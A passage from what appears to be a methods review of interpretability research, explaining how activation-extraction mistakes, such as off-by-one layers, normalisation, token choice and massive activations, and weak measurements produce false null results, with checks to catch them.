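In the last row, the code reads the right token, so checking the index would not reveal the error. No other index holds the right values either, so the researcher has to run the model again. In models with added position vectors, such as GPT-2, left padding also shifts the real tokens to later positions, which changes their activations even with a correct mask unless the code renumbers the positions.

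### Counting layers

Hugging Face's Transformers library can return a model's hidden activations as a list called `hidden_states`. Entry 0 is normally the embedding, before any block has run. Block numbering also starts at 0, so the output of block 0 is `hidden_states[1]` and the output of block 19 is `hidden_states[20]`. Someone who reads `hidden_states[19]` to get the output of block 19 gets its input instead.

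Reading the residual stream one layer off often matters little for a probe, because each block only adds to the stream and activations at neighbouring layers tend to be similar. But if block 19 is the one that writes a feature, a probe on that block's input can miss the feature completely.

Patching is more sensitive to off-by-one layer errors. Suppose a researcher saves `hidden_states[20]` from one run and writes it over the output of block 20 in another. The saved vector is the input of block 20, so the patch also removes whatever that block would have added. Any change in the model's answer could then come from the missing block rather than from the difference between the two runs. A simple test is to patch a run with its own activations. This should leave the output unchanged, but the off-by-one error will usually change it.

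Even a rule fixed in advance may not identify a single layer. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested how much hidden activations add to predictions based on a model's prompt and output. They chose the layer at 0.7 of each model's depth, which prevented them from picking whichever layer scored best. One of their models, Qwen2.5-7B, has 28 blocks, and 0.7 × 28 = 19.6. Someone repeating the study from this rule alone could round to 19 or 20 and then use the number for either a list entry or a block:

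| Number | Vector if it means a list entry | Vector if it means a block's output |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | x₁₉ | x₂₀ |
| 20 | x₂₀ | x₂₁ |

That leaves three possible vectors. The choice among them could matter, since adding the hidden activations raised this model's AUROC by only 0.0016 on open-ended questions.

The last entry in the list often doesn't follow the numbering, because many models normalise the residual stream once more after the final block and the library may return only the normalised version. RMSNorm, for example, removes the vector's size. If its learned weights are all 1, the vectors [3, 4] and [6, 8] both become about [0.85, 1.13]. A property that the network stores only in the vector's size would then be missing from the last entry, even though the final block's output contains it. A sudden change at the end of a plot of layers may also come from the normalisation rather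 than the final block.

### Logit reconstruction and exact replay

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether Gemma 4 31B, when choosing between two actions in a small symbolic maze, represents where the rejected action would have led. For each prompt, the code recorded 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers at the last token before the answer, including the final state both before and after normalisation. The count fits a model with 60 blocks: one embedding, 59 intermediate outputs, and the two versions of the final state.

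The final state allows a direct check, because the network computes its logits from it. In simplified form,

logits = U · norm(x_N)

where x_N is the raw output of the last of N blocks and U is the output matrix. Sion computed the logits again from each stored version, applying the normalisation only to the raw one, and compared them with the original logits. No logit in the vocabulary could differ by more than 0.25, and the model's choice between the two actions had to stay the same.

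On the development data, the largest differences were 0.195 for the normalised version and 0.205 for the raw one. On the test data, the largest was 0.1952. Small differences are normal in bf16, the low-precision number format the model used. Between 16 and 32, for example, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart.

Taking the vector from the wrong token, leaving out the normalisation or applying it twice would normally give very different logits. The comparison has to use the logits that produced the model's recorded answer, because if the code takes both the vector and the logits from the same wrong position, they will agree.

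The separate condition on the model's choice is useful because a difference below 0.25 can still reverse a close decision. A similar case stopped the first capture of the development data. Two tokens were nearly tied for the highest logit in the vocabulary, and rounding changed their order, although the choice between the two actions stayed the same. Sion kept no activations from that run and changed the procedure to log such near-ties. The next run logged ties or near-ties on 14 of 4,800 prompts.

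Logit reconstruction provides little evidence that the middle layers were extracted correctly. The probe that Sion selected used vector 32. If the code had stored vector 31 under that number, the final state and its logits would have been just as accurate. A researcher can test a middle layer by putting its stored vectors for all token positions back into the model, running the remaining blocks and comparing the resulting logits with the original ones.

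The capture also included 20 exact replays, in which the model processed a prompt again and the code compared the new activations with the stored ones bit by bit. All 20 matched. Replays can expose faults that vary from run to run, such as code that reads an array before a copy has finished. If such a fault affected 10% of prompts and always showed up on replay, 20 replays would find it with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. For a fault affecting 1% of prompts, the probability would be 0.18. Replays cannot find a consistent mistake, because code that always reads the wrong token returns the same wrong vector each time.

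Exact replay is realistic here because the prompt is fixed and the answer needs only one forward pass. It is harder with longer generated text, where a rounding difference can change one token and then everything after it. This may help explain why fewer than half of the outputs in Gulati and Wunder's study were identical across runs.

Sion does not report that the choice between raw and normalised states changed any result. The probe had to identify a place on the rejected path in both prompts of a pair. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 test pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. The search for the best probe had included both the raw and normalised versions of the final state, and no layer exceeded 3.0% on the development data, where guessing would give about 2.8%. Using the normalised state by mistake therefore cannot explain this null result. The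 probe could still have been too weak to find a signal, and Sion does not claim that the network lacks the information.

### When the dictionary chooses the token

In the study that reported the outdated files, Noël mainly examined a problem that can arise when the code works exactly as intended. Researchers often test whether a feature of a sparse autoencoder matters by removing it from the residual stream at one token:

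h → h − a·d

where h is the activation at that token, a is how strongly the feature is active and d is the feature's direction. They then measure how much the model's predictions change. A feature is usually active at many tokens, and researchers commonly test it where it is most active. That token depends on the autoencoder, so two autoencoders may be tested at different tokens even when they contain nearly the same feature.

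Noël trained six autoencoders on each of two Gemma models. The six for each model started from the same values, so that feature number 50 would mean much the same in each, and differed only in training choices such as the learning rate. Two autoencoders trained on the same model agreed on a feature's most active token in only 13.9% of cases for Gemma 2 2B and 11.3% for Gemma 3 1B. For Gemma 2 2B, picking at random among the tokens where the feature was active would have produced 3.5% agreement.

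He then compared the usual method with one that tested all six autoencoders at the same tokens. The table shows how much of the variation in measured effects appeared to come from differences between autoencoders on particular features.

| Model | Each autoencoder's own tokens | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Most of the apparent disagreement came from the choice of token. In an earlier version of the paper, Noël concluded that a feature's causal importance is not a property of the feature, but withdrew this claim after making the comparison at shared tokens.

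The choice of shared tokens could have favoured agreement, because his rule preferred tokens where all six autoencoders were strongly active. With a less selective rule, the figure stayed at 0.0% for Gemma 2 2B but rose to 6.3% for Gemma 3 1B, so part of that model's improvement depended on the rule. The comparison also covers only features that were active at a common token in all six autoencoders.

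The problem also occurs outside his own small autoencoders. In six that Google released for Gemma 2 2B, matched features had the same most active token in 30% to 48% of cases, depending on the pair of autoencoders. Agreement among his own autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B fell from 18.1% to 10.0% when the text grew from 96 to 1,536 sequences, because a longer text has more tokens that could be the most active.

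Including the first token had an even larger effect. In these models, that token is a special marker for the start of the text, and it has an unusually large activation that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. Without the marker, one of Google's autoencoders had an explained variance of 0.863, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. With it, the explained variance was −3.5, so the squared reconstruction error was 4.5 times the variance of the activations. A researcher who forgot to exclude the marker could conclude that a good autoencoder had failed.

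### Where a choice becomes an error

Reading a given position is defensible if the researcher states which one it is and limits the claim to what that position can show. An extraction error occurs when the code reads a different position from the one stated. Sion read a formatting token just before the answer and reports this, so the choice is defensible. If the paper had described that vector as coming from the last word of the maze description, it would have been an extraction error.

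Researchers can test each autoencoder at its own most active token without making an extraction error, provided they report it. But if the tokens differ, it is a mistake to attribute a difference in results to the autoencoders alone. Noël therefore recommends reporting the position of each measurement and the number of positions tested per feature. He checked five published papers on removing single features and found that most did not state the position, although he notes that the researchers may have controlled for it without saying so.

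The right token position also depends on the research question. On multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues read the activation at the letter the model gave as its answer. This was reasonable because they wanted to detect wrong answers after the model had given them. The same activation could not support a claim about what information the model had represented before it answered.

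## When the activations are right but the measurement cannot detect the signal

A study can report a false null even when its code reads the intended token at the intended layer. This happens when the measurement gives a similar number whether or not the signal is present. Orion Reblitz-Richardson encountered several such cases while studying how language models refuse requests, and *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* documents six failures from that work.

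The models were OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. In the companion paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked whether a model draws on its representation of right and wrong when it refuses a harmful request. One way to test this is to compare directions in the residual stream.

### Projecting a direction onto a subspace

A simple way to find a direction is to average the activations for one kind of text and subtract the average for another. Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the average for neutral texts from the average for moral texts in each of three datasets. The three directions span a three-dimensional "moral subspace". The refusal direction is the average for requests the model refuses minus the average for requests it complies with.

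Projecting a direction v onto a subspace keeps only the part of v that lies inside it. The score is the length of that part divided by the length of v:

score = |Pv| / |v|

Suppose the subspace is spanned by the first two coordinate axes of a three-dimensional space, and v is [3, 0, 4]. Then Pv is [3, 0, 0] and the score is 3/5 = 0.6. A direction entirely inside the subspace scores 1, and one at right angles to it scores 0.

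Random directions also lie partly inside any subspace. If the subspace has k dimensions and the whole space has d, a random direction typically scores about √(k/d). OLMo-3's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so a random direction would score about √(3/4096) ≈ 0.027 against a three-dimensional subspace, and a score of 0.3 would be far above chance.

However, activations vary much more along some directions than others. Reblitz-Richardson therefore draws random directions with the same covariance as the activations, so they tend to point where the activations vary most. The random reference is the 95th percentile of these directions' scores. A direction must score at least 0.05 above it to count as lying in the subspace.

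### The participation ratio

The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions the activations really use:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along its perpendicular main axes. With two eigenvalues of 5, the ratio is 10²/50 = 2, because both dimensions contribute equally. With eigenvalues of 9 and 1 it is 10²/82 ≈ 1.22, and with 10 and 0 it is 1. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, recommends the ratio over counting dimensions, because many dimensions may contribute very little.

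*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the participation ratio underestimates dimensionality when there are few samples. If activations varied equally in 60 dimensions, 64 texts would give a ratio of about 31. Reblitz-Richardson at first rejected any position with a ratio below 30, but dropped the fixed threshold partly for this reason. The newer rule compares the ratio with the ratio for the same data after each coordinate is shuffled separately, which keeps the variances but destroys the correlations.

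### Moral directions that score below random ones

As a positive control for the projection test, Reblitz-Richardson projected each moral direction onto the plane spanned by the other two. All three come from texts about morality, so they should overlap.

OLMo-3's moral directions scored 0.52 to 0.64 on the tokens of the text itself, well above the random reference of 0.26. At the decision token, a formatting token just before the model's reply, they scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the random reference of 0.557.

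A low score at the decision token cannot show that a direction is unrelated to morality, because even the moral directions score low there. If the refusal direction had scored 0.4 at this token, a researcher might have concluded without justification that it had nothing to do with morality.

Random scores are so high because activations at the decision token vary in few dimensions. Their participation ratio is 14.7, compared with 40.4 for activations averaged over the text. In a space of 14.7 equal dimensions, a three-dimensional subspace captures about √(3/14.7) ≈ 0.45 of a typical random direction. Only attention can make this token's vector differ between prompts, which may be why it varies in so few dimensions.

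The 0.45 is a typical value and the 0.557 is a 95th percentile, so they don't have to match. The companion paper presents them as independent estimates that agree, but the calibration paper treats the comparison only as a check that their sizes are sensible.

The control and the reference may also not be fully comparable. Each moral direction is projected onto a plane, but the random directions appear to be projected onto all three dimensions, which capture more of any direction. Scaling the reference by √(2/3) would lower it to about 0.45, within the range of the moral scores, but the control would still not stand out from chance.

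A broken extraction could produce the same pattern, because a moral direction computed from the wrong vectors would be mostly noise. The companion paper has evidence against this. The refusal direction also comes from the decision token, and when Reblitz-Richardson removed it from OLMo-3's weights, refusals fell from 25% to zero. A direction from the wrong token would be unlikely to have that effect. The decision token may still contain little moral information. If so, the control is not a signal known to be present, and the low score would be uninformative for that reason too.

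The participation ratio alone does not show whether the test works:

| Model and position | Participation ratio | Moral directions | Random reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 Instruct, text | 40.4 | 0.52–0.64 | 0.26 |
| OLMo-3 Instruct, decision token | 14.7 | 0.40–0.47 | 0.557 |
| OLMo-3 Think, written reasoning | 9.7 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, written reasoning | 5.1 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, decision token | 9.4 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

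At GPT-OSS's decision token, the ratio is lower than OLMo-3's, but the moral directions still score above the reference. Llama's decision token has a similar ratio of 10.2 and a random reference of only 0.148. The √(k/d) rule would give 0.54, but it assumes the subspace lies within the few dimensions the activations use. If most of it lies elsewhere, random directions will score low. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the control, rather than the ratio, should determine whether a position is usable.

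For measurements at the decision token, the calibration paper recommends comparing two directions that both come from that token. The cosine between OLMo-3's refusal direction and its direction for approving or disapproving moral judgements was 0.10, so the two were nearly perpendicular. The 95th percentile for random pairs was 0.41.

Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as active separation between refusal and judgement, which is too strong. In 15 equal dimensions, nearly three in ten random pairs of directions would be at least as close to perpendicular. With the required margin of 0.05, even a cosine of 0.45 would not have counted as a connection.

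Another experiment in the companion paper suggests a connection. Removing the judgement direction while OLMo-3 generated its replies raised refusals from 62 to 74 out of 100 harmful requests, whereas removing random directions left the number at 62. It is unclear whether moral judgement itself caused the change, but two nearly perpendicular directions can evidently affect the same behaviour.

### A few very large coordinates

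On Qwen, the random reference was 0.92 even on ordinary text, compared with 0.36 on Llama and 0.26 on OLMo-3. With the margin of 0.05, a direction on Qwen would need to score 0.97 to count as lying in the moral subspace, so a score of 0.9 would produce a null result.

The cause is massive activations, which are coordinates with values far larger than the rest. One coordinate accounts for 59% of the variance in Qwen and one accounts for 32% in Llama, but the largest in OLMo-3 accounts for only 1.4%. These coordinates dominate random directions with the same covariance, as well as any subspace with a sizeable component along them.

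Here is an example with four coordinates, where the first has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1:

| | Random direction | Direction spanning the subspace | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | [80, 0.5, −1, 1] | [10, 1, 0, 0] | 0.995 |
| Standardised | [0.8, 0.5, −1, 1] | [0.1, 1, 0, 0] | 0.34 |

The first coordinate accounts for almost all of the raw score. Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so the other three also count. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) describes this remedy for cosine similarity, which has the same problem.

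In the calibration paper, standardising raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen, from 1.5 to 89 in Llama and from 43 to 94 in OLMo-3. Qwen's ratio of 1.0 before standardising means that nearly all the variance lay along one direction. If the 59% figure comes from the same data, several coordinates must have varied together, because one coordinate with 59% of the variance could not produce a ratio that low by itself.

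Standardising would not have fixed the test at OLMo-3's decision token, where the largest coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance. It lowered the random reference there only from 0.557 to 0.52. In Llama, the large coordinate affects ordinary text but not the decision token, where standardising lowered the random reference only from 0.148 to 0.114.

Reblitz-Richardson checked the method on OLMo-3, where raw and standardised activations led to the same conclusion. This is reassuring for a model without massive activations, but it doesn't show that standardising gives the right answer in Qwen or Llama.

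In one comparison, the refusal direction appeared either more or less closely tied to the moral subspace than the control directions, depending on the correction used. After standardising, refusal scored 0.20 and the controls 0.10. After removing the largest coordinates instead, refusal scored 0.21 and the controls 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that neither result was reliable and that the test needed a different token position or prompt format.

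Other groups have also found evidence of the general problem. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model. The Llama result seems to conflict with the large coordinate in Llama-3.1-8B, but the model versions differ, and the values can depend heavily on which tokens a study includes.

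*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how much of the variance in a model's activations lies along its main axis. Leaving out the first token of each text cut this share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but only from 92% to 88% in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-160M, sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds shared 4% of their top 50 features when trained on the original activations, but 86% once the researchers had removed the main axis. Had they not removed it, they could easily have concluded that the features depend on the random seed.

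Massive activations can also make directions look more similar than they are. They had this effect on the directions for negation in different languages in two Gemma 3 models, so *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) set the largest coordinates to zero before comparing the directions.

Removing or shrinking a large coordinate can discard real information. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that some coordinates with extreme values in the last layer help models predict common words. A study of word prediction that removed or shrank these coordinates could create a new false null.

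### Outcomes that cannot move

Llama's refusals also posed a problem for activation patching. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between paired requests, one harmful and one harmless. In OLMo-3, the patch shifted the activation along the refusal direction by −0.083 on average. In Llama, some shifts were positive and others negative, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31.

The patch seemed to work, because it consistently shifted Llama's moral judgements. But Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, so its refusal score had little room to move. Reblitz-Richardson considered running more pairs, but first used the saved data to estimate how precise the result could be. The analysis divided one effect on refusal by another that was close to zero, which gave a confidence interval from −2.3 to 4.9. No feasible number of pairs would have narrowed it enough.

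A similar problem produced a null result that later reversed. GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into that reasoning. An argument that a harmful request was harmless changed none of seven refusals. Seven cases are too few to show that the model's decision was fixed, because an argument that changes 35% of refusals would still change none of seven about 5% of the time. A series of increasingly strong arguments changed six of ten refusals, and five of ten in a repeat.

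Some outcomes, such as generated text, change only in steps. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that an intervention can alter the probabilities of a model's next tokens without altering the text. If the model always picks the most likely token, the text stays identical until a different token becomes the most likely. Zero effect on the text therefore doesn't show that the intervention had no effect on the model.

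The layer can also be too late. Reblitz-Richardson compared the effect of adding harmful content with the effect of removing it:

A = (|adding| − |removing|) / (|adding| + |removing|)

Removing harmful content had a consistent effect on Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14, but by layer 16 the model's refusal was apparently already determined. At layer 16, A was +0.82 in Llama and −0.20 in OLMo-3, which made it look as if harmful content could push Llama towards refusal but removing it could not undo the decision.

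At layer 12, A was −0.28 in Llama and −0.54 in OLMo-3, so the gap between the models fell from 1.03 to 0.26. The confidence intervals overlap (−0.47 to 0.03 for Llama and −0.81 to −0.32 for OLMo-3), and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

### How large an effect a null rules out

Even a valid measurement can miss a real effect if it uses too few examples. A common guide is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a given probability, usually 80%. At 80%, it is about 2.8 times the standard error for a two-sided test at the 5% level.

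*Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of AI agents whose tools fail without warning, reports the minimum detectable effect for six comparisons that found no clear effect. In one, the agents completed the same number of tasks with and without the treatment, but the minimum detectable effect was 17 percentage points. The confidence interval from the actual data ran from −5.3 to 5.3 points, which ruled out effects larger than 5.3 points in either direction. The interval is probably narrower than the minimum detectable effect would suggest because it accounts for the same tasks appearing in both conditions.

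Comparing two effects by whether each exceeds the detectable minimum can be misleading. Reblitz-Richardson's refusal patch had a minimum detectable effect of 0.0238. If one patch had an effect of 0.025 and another 0.022, only the first would exceed it, even though the two effects would be almost the same. The programme's earlier conclusion that refusal relied on features outside the moral subspace came from this kind of comparison, using 11 pairs of requests. After testing 23 pairs and comparing the effects directly, Reblitz-Richardson replaced that conclusion with a weaker one.

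Researchers can also plant signals of known size in simulated data and count how many a test finds. *Excess Separability* did this in two simulations, where its probe found 86% and 78% of signals of size 1.5 and all signals of size 3, but had too little power below size 1. The probe's comparison depended on a surface feature of the texts that the researchers had to choose. A poor choice cut the power from 0.825 to 0.450 without raising the false-positive rate above 5%, so a false-positive check would not have revealed the loss.

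A study still needs a power calculation even if its positive controls pass. In the physiological part of *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, the controls passed for individual participants, but each participant had only 30 trials, which the researchers later found were too few to detect any plausible effect.

A positive control can also be much stronger than the effect under study. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured how training changed which features of a language model are active together. As a positive control, the method had to detect at least one kind of training, and it easily detected supervised fine-tuning, which moved the model further from its starting point than repeated runs were from one another.

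A short period of reinforcement learning showed no such effect. The trained model's distances from the starting model, 0.034 to 0.039, were about the same as the distances between runs. Yet the trained model answered more held-out questions correctly, so something in it must have changed. Chen and colleagues therefore report that they did not detect a change in the features, and do not claim that reinforcement learning left them unchanged.

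### Four rules and the evidence for them

The calibration paper reduces its advice to four rules:

1. Compare the result with random directions and with a positive control at the same position.
2. If an intervention gives erratic results, check whether it moves another outcome that it should affect.
3. Calculate the minimum detectable effect before running the experiment.
4. Report the layer relative to the point where the model commits to its answer, and compare models at layers before that point.

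The positive control has the best support from outside the programme. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether removing sparse autoencoder features made a model worse at predicting a particular word. When applied to directions chosen to affect that word, the method detected 90% of them in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-410M, removing these directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the controls could not validate the test.

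This affects how strongly a failed test counts against a feature. In Pythia-160M, 40% of the features passed, and most of the others probably lacked the specific effect if real features are about as easy to detect as the controls. In Pythia-410M, a feature could equally have failed because the test missed its effect.

Another of the six failures shows why a check needs both an upper and a lower limit. Reblitz-Richardson split the vector written along OLMo-3's refusal direction into contributions from individual components. As fractions of the total, these should add up to 1, but they added up to 3.05. The check still passed because it only required a sum of at least 0.90. The code had left out a normalisation that OLMo-3 applies to each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. Including it brought the sum to 0.9999. This failure is closer to an extraction error, because the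 code used the blocks' raw outputs instead of the normalised outputs that are added to the stream.

The evidence for the full set of rules comes from only one research programme and four models, and each failure appeared in only one or two of the models. OLMo-3, for example, is the only model in which moral directions have been shown to score below random ones at the decision token. Massive activations are much better established because several groups have found them.

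The paper also covers only failures that Reblitz-Richardson noticed, so it gives no estimate of how many the rules would miss. One error appeared in an earlier published paper, which reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones. Correcting for the larger size of late-layer activations reduced the ratio to about 2. A fresh rereading after publication exposed the mistake, and Reblitz-Richardson does not claim that the rules would have caught it beforehand.

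## Categories of extraction error and the checks that find them

A researcher who gets a null result needs checks that distinguish wrong activations from a test too weak to find the signal. The table below groups errors by where they enter the pipeline. This is not an established classification, and some errors fit more than one row.

| Category | Example | Typical symptom | Effect on a signal | Cheapest check |
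|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing captured | Hooks for Pythia-6.9B looked up under another model's layer names | All zeros, AUROC exactly 0.5 | Hides it | Count hook calls |
| Incomplete capture | OpenVLA recorder that keeps the last decoding pass | Fewer stored vectors than hook calls | Usually hides it | Compare the two counts |
| Values changed after capture | Later layers add to the saved tensor in place | Same vector at several layers | Hides or invents it | Test whether two layers' arrays are equal |
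| Wrong location | Final reasoning step read from an earlier step | Plausible values that vary with the prompt | Usually hides it, but can leak the answer or the text length | Print the token at each stored index |
| Wrong model or basis | OLMo-3 port with an unfilled attention weight | Identical vectors for different prompts, or poor reconstruction by a dictionary | Usually hides it | Compare one prompt with the original model |
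| Wrong pairing with inputs or labels | Label file with a missing row | Normal activations, score near 0.5 | Usually hides it, but can invent one if the mismatch follows the label | Save an identifier with each vector |
| Faulty processing | Undefined correlation recorded as zero | Exact zeros or other suspiciously round results | Hides or invents it | Count NaN and infinite values before each summary |

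Wrong pairing and faulty processing can occur even when every stored vector is correct, so they are not always extraction errors in the strict sense. They belong in the comparison because they lead to the same false null. They are often the easiest to repair, since the researcher can rerun the analysis on the saved files. The other faults usually require running the network again, unless the code saved every token position and only the index was wrong.

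### An order of checks

These checks run roughly from cheap to expensive:

| Order | Check | A pass shows | It can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count hook calls and check array shapes | The hook ran as often as expected and its output was kept | Wrong token, layer or values |
| 2 | Look for zeros, NaN and constant rows | The array contains finite numbers that vary | Real activations from the wrong place |
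| 3 | Change the input | The vectors depend on the prompt | Wrong location, partly scrambled context |
| 4 | Extract the same vector by an independent path | The values come from the intended layer and token | Faults that both paths share |
| 5 | Intervene at the recorded site | Changes there reach the output | A wrong site that also affects the output |
| 6 | Recover a planted signal | Capture, storage, pairing and analysis work for that signal | Weaker signals or signals of another form |
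| 7 | Run a positive control | The method can detect something the network represents | Effects much weaker than the control |

Researchers can reasonably interpret a null result as a finding about the network only after the pipeline passes these checks. A researcher with little time could start with the planted-signal test, because it covers most of the pipeline at once. If that test fails, the quicker checks help locate the fault.

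### Counts, constants and changed inputs

The expected number of hook calls has to come from how the model runs, not from the saved file. OpenVLA generates seven tokens for each action, so a hook on one layer should fire 1,540 times in an episode of 220 environment steps. A recorder that overwrites the earlier passes in each step would save only 220 vectors. Someone who expects one vector per step would think the file was complete, and only a counter inside the hook would show that 1,320 vectors were missing.

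For a hook that saves one token position per call, a few lines cover the first two checks:

```python
assert calls == steps * passes_per_step
assert acts.shape == (calls, width)
assert torch.isfinite(acts).all()
assert not (acts == acts[0]).all()
```

The last line tests for exact equality because correct activations can be very similar. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that every vector they recorded from π0.5 on a physical robot shared a common offset, which made up 88% to 95% of its length. If the rest of each vector is unrelated to the offset and to the other vectors, the cosine similarity between any two is about 0.88² to 0.95², or 0.77 to 0.90. A check that flagged highly similar rows could reject this correct recording. Because of the offset, no sparsity setting produced a usable sparse autoencoder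 until the researchers subtracted the average vector.

The context-sensitivity canary that exposed the faulty OLMo-3 port works by changing the input. The opposite check compares inputs that must give identical activations, and it can reveal a spurious signal. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, report a result for which this check would be useful. They wrote physics problems in sets of four that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of a laboratory, and looked for activations that predict a drop in the model's confidence in the right answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on how much the activations varied within each set scored highest at layer 0, with an AUROC of 0.702. They describe this layer as the token embeddings before any processing and make no claim about monitoring Llama.

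That score should be impossible if the probe read the last prompt token, as their main probe did, because all four versions end in the same words and so have identical last-token embeddings. The vectors may have come from the output of the first block, or from the token that changes between versions. Comparing the four stored vectors for one problem would show whether they are identical, as last-token embeddings should be.

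### An independent path to the same vector

An independent path might be a hook on one side and the model library's own list of hidden activations on the other. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, describes a mismatch that this comparison would catch. Mamba is a language model that carries information along the text in a running state instead of using attention. Each of its blocks returns two arrays, the block's own output m and the residual stream r from before that output is added. The residual stream after the block is therefore

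h = m + r

Code that saves only r captures the vector from one block too early. Jiang found that the difference was 31% of the size of the true vector in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end. Rounding in the usual low-precision formats causes differences of around 1% or less, so comparing the saved vector with the true one on a single prompt would expose the error.

Writing to the stream raises the same problem. To change the stream from h to h′, Jiang's code sets the block's output to m′ = h′ − r, and the same module handles all reading and writing. Jiang also dropped a comparison of two kinds of ablation on Pythia's final block because both had been fitted to one tensor and applied to another. The code had read the stream after the final normalisation but written to it before.

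Two extraction paths can produce matching vectors that are both wrong, for example if they use the same incomplete set of weights or receive the same wrongly built prompt. It's better for the second path to start from the original model and the original text.

### Interventions at the recorded site

Mishra and colleagues ran pass/fail checks before their experiments. Patching changed a logit by 30.55 in Qwen2.5-7B and by 25.72 in Llama-3.1-8B, and both models also passed checks of extraction and of consistency between repeated runs. With the other logits unchanged, a shift of 25.72 changes a token's odds by a factor of more than a hundred billion, so the patch clearly affected the output. But a patch at the wrong token could also have a large effect, and the validation table does not identify the activation they replaced or give the smallest change that would have passed.

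The third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, has "n/a" in the patching column and passed only the gates for log-probabilities and repeatability. It normally writes out its reasoning between two markers before answering, but it did not produce the markers on the validation prompt. Mishra and colleagues never resolved this. They say no result depends on it, but they repeat the caveat when interpreting DeepSeek's responses to different kinds of irrelevant detail.

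The missing patching result matters because Mishra and colleagues also report a null result on DeepSeek. In Qwen, they switched off four attention heads at layer 16 in 20 sets of problems. The average recovery was 1.870, where 1 means that the drop in confidence disappears, while random changes of equal size gave 0.021. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or DeepSeek. A hook that does nothing is unlikely to explain the Llama result, because Llama passed the patching gate, but the gates do not rule it out for DeepSeek. Mishra and colleagues limit their causal claim to Qwen and warn that their measure is unstable when the original drop is small.

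Sometimes a model's architecture determines the exact result that a patch must produce. Jiang patched activations in Mamba-130M between a clean input and a corrupted one and, like Marín, measured what fraction of the logit difference each patch recovered. After the final block, only normalisation and the output layer remain, and both treat each position separately. Replacing the final block's output at the answer position must therefore recover a fraction of exactly 1. Jiang obtained 1.000 on both tasks, with 200 pairs of inputs for each of four training runs.

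Patching one block earlier gave a recovery of 0.975 on one task and 0.984 on the other. A check that accepted any recovery within 5% of 1 would therefore have passed code that patched the wrong block, so the tolerance should be close to rounding error. Like logit reconstruction, the test provides little evidence about hooks in the middle of the network.

Edits at some sites in a model cannot affect the output even if the hook works. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, switched off features in OpenVLA and π0.5 while simulated robots carried out tasks. They left out layer 17 of π0.5's vision-language backbone. The model discards that layer's output after building the key-value cache, so any edit there would have produced a null result.

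Layer 16 is harder to interpret, because an edit to its output can affect only the keys and values of layer 17. Robots succeeded in 96.7% of runs without edits and in 95% to 97% when the researchers switched off single features at layer 16. Success also stayed near the baseline when they switched off 16 random features together. At layer 0, switching off 16 features cut success on one set of tasks from 97.8% to 8.0%, so edits there clearly affected the robot's actions. The layer-16 results could mean that the layer has little influence, but they would look the same if the hook had failed to apply the edits. Comparing layer 17's keys with and without an edit would distinguish these explanations without running the robot.

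Jin and colleagues made two other checks on their choice of activations. They repeated the backbone analysis excluding the positions for text padding and an absent camera, and single-feature edits still left success close to the baseline. They did not retrain the sparse autoencoders, which had been trained on all positions. They also compared two hook sites at layer 31 of OpenVLA. Switching off highly ranked features left average success at 75.2% with the hook on the MLP output and 51.6% with it on the residual stream, so a study that confused the two sites could substantially misjudge the effect.

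The output also needs to change in the expected direction. Ahmed and colleagues named sparse autoencoder features after robot movements and tested the names by holding each feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92 for twelve of fourteen movements. For those twelve, other features and random directions raised it by no more than 0.08. In π0.5, the same intervention moved the simulated arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction, so a check that required only some change would have passed in both models.

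### Interventions that leave the information in place

An intervention can change a network's activations and still fail to test what the researcher intended. A common method is to delete a probe's direction from the activations and measure the model's accuracy. If accuracy barely falls, the researcher concludes that the model did not need the information the probe detects.

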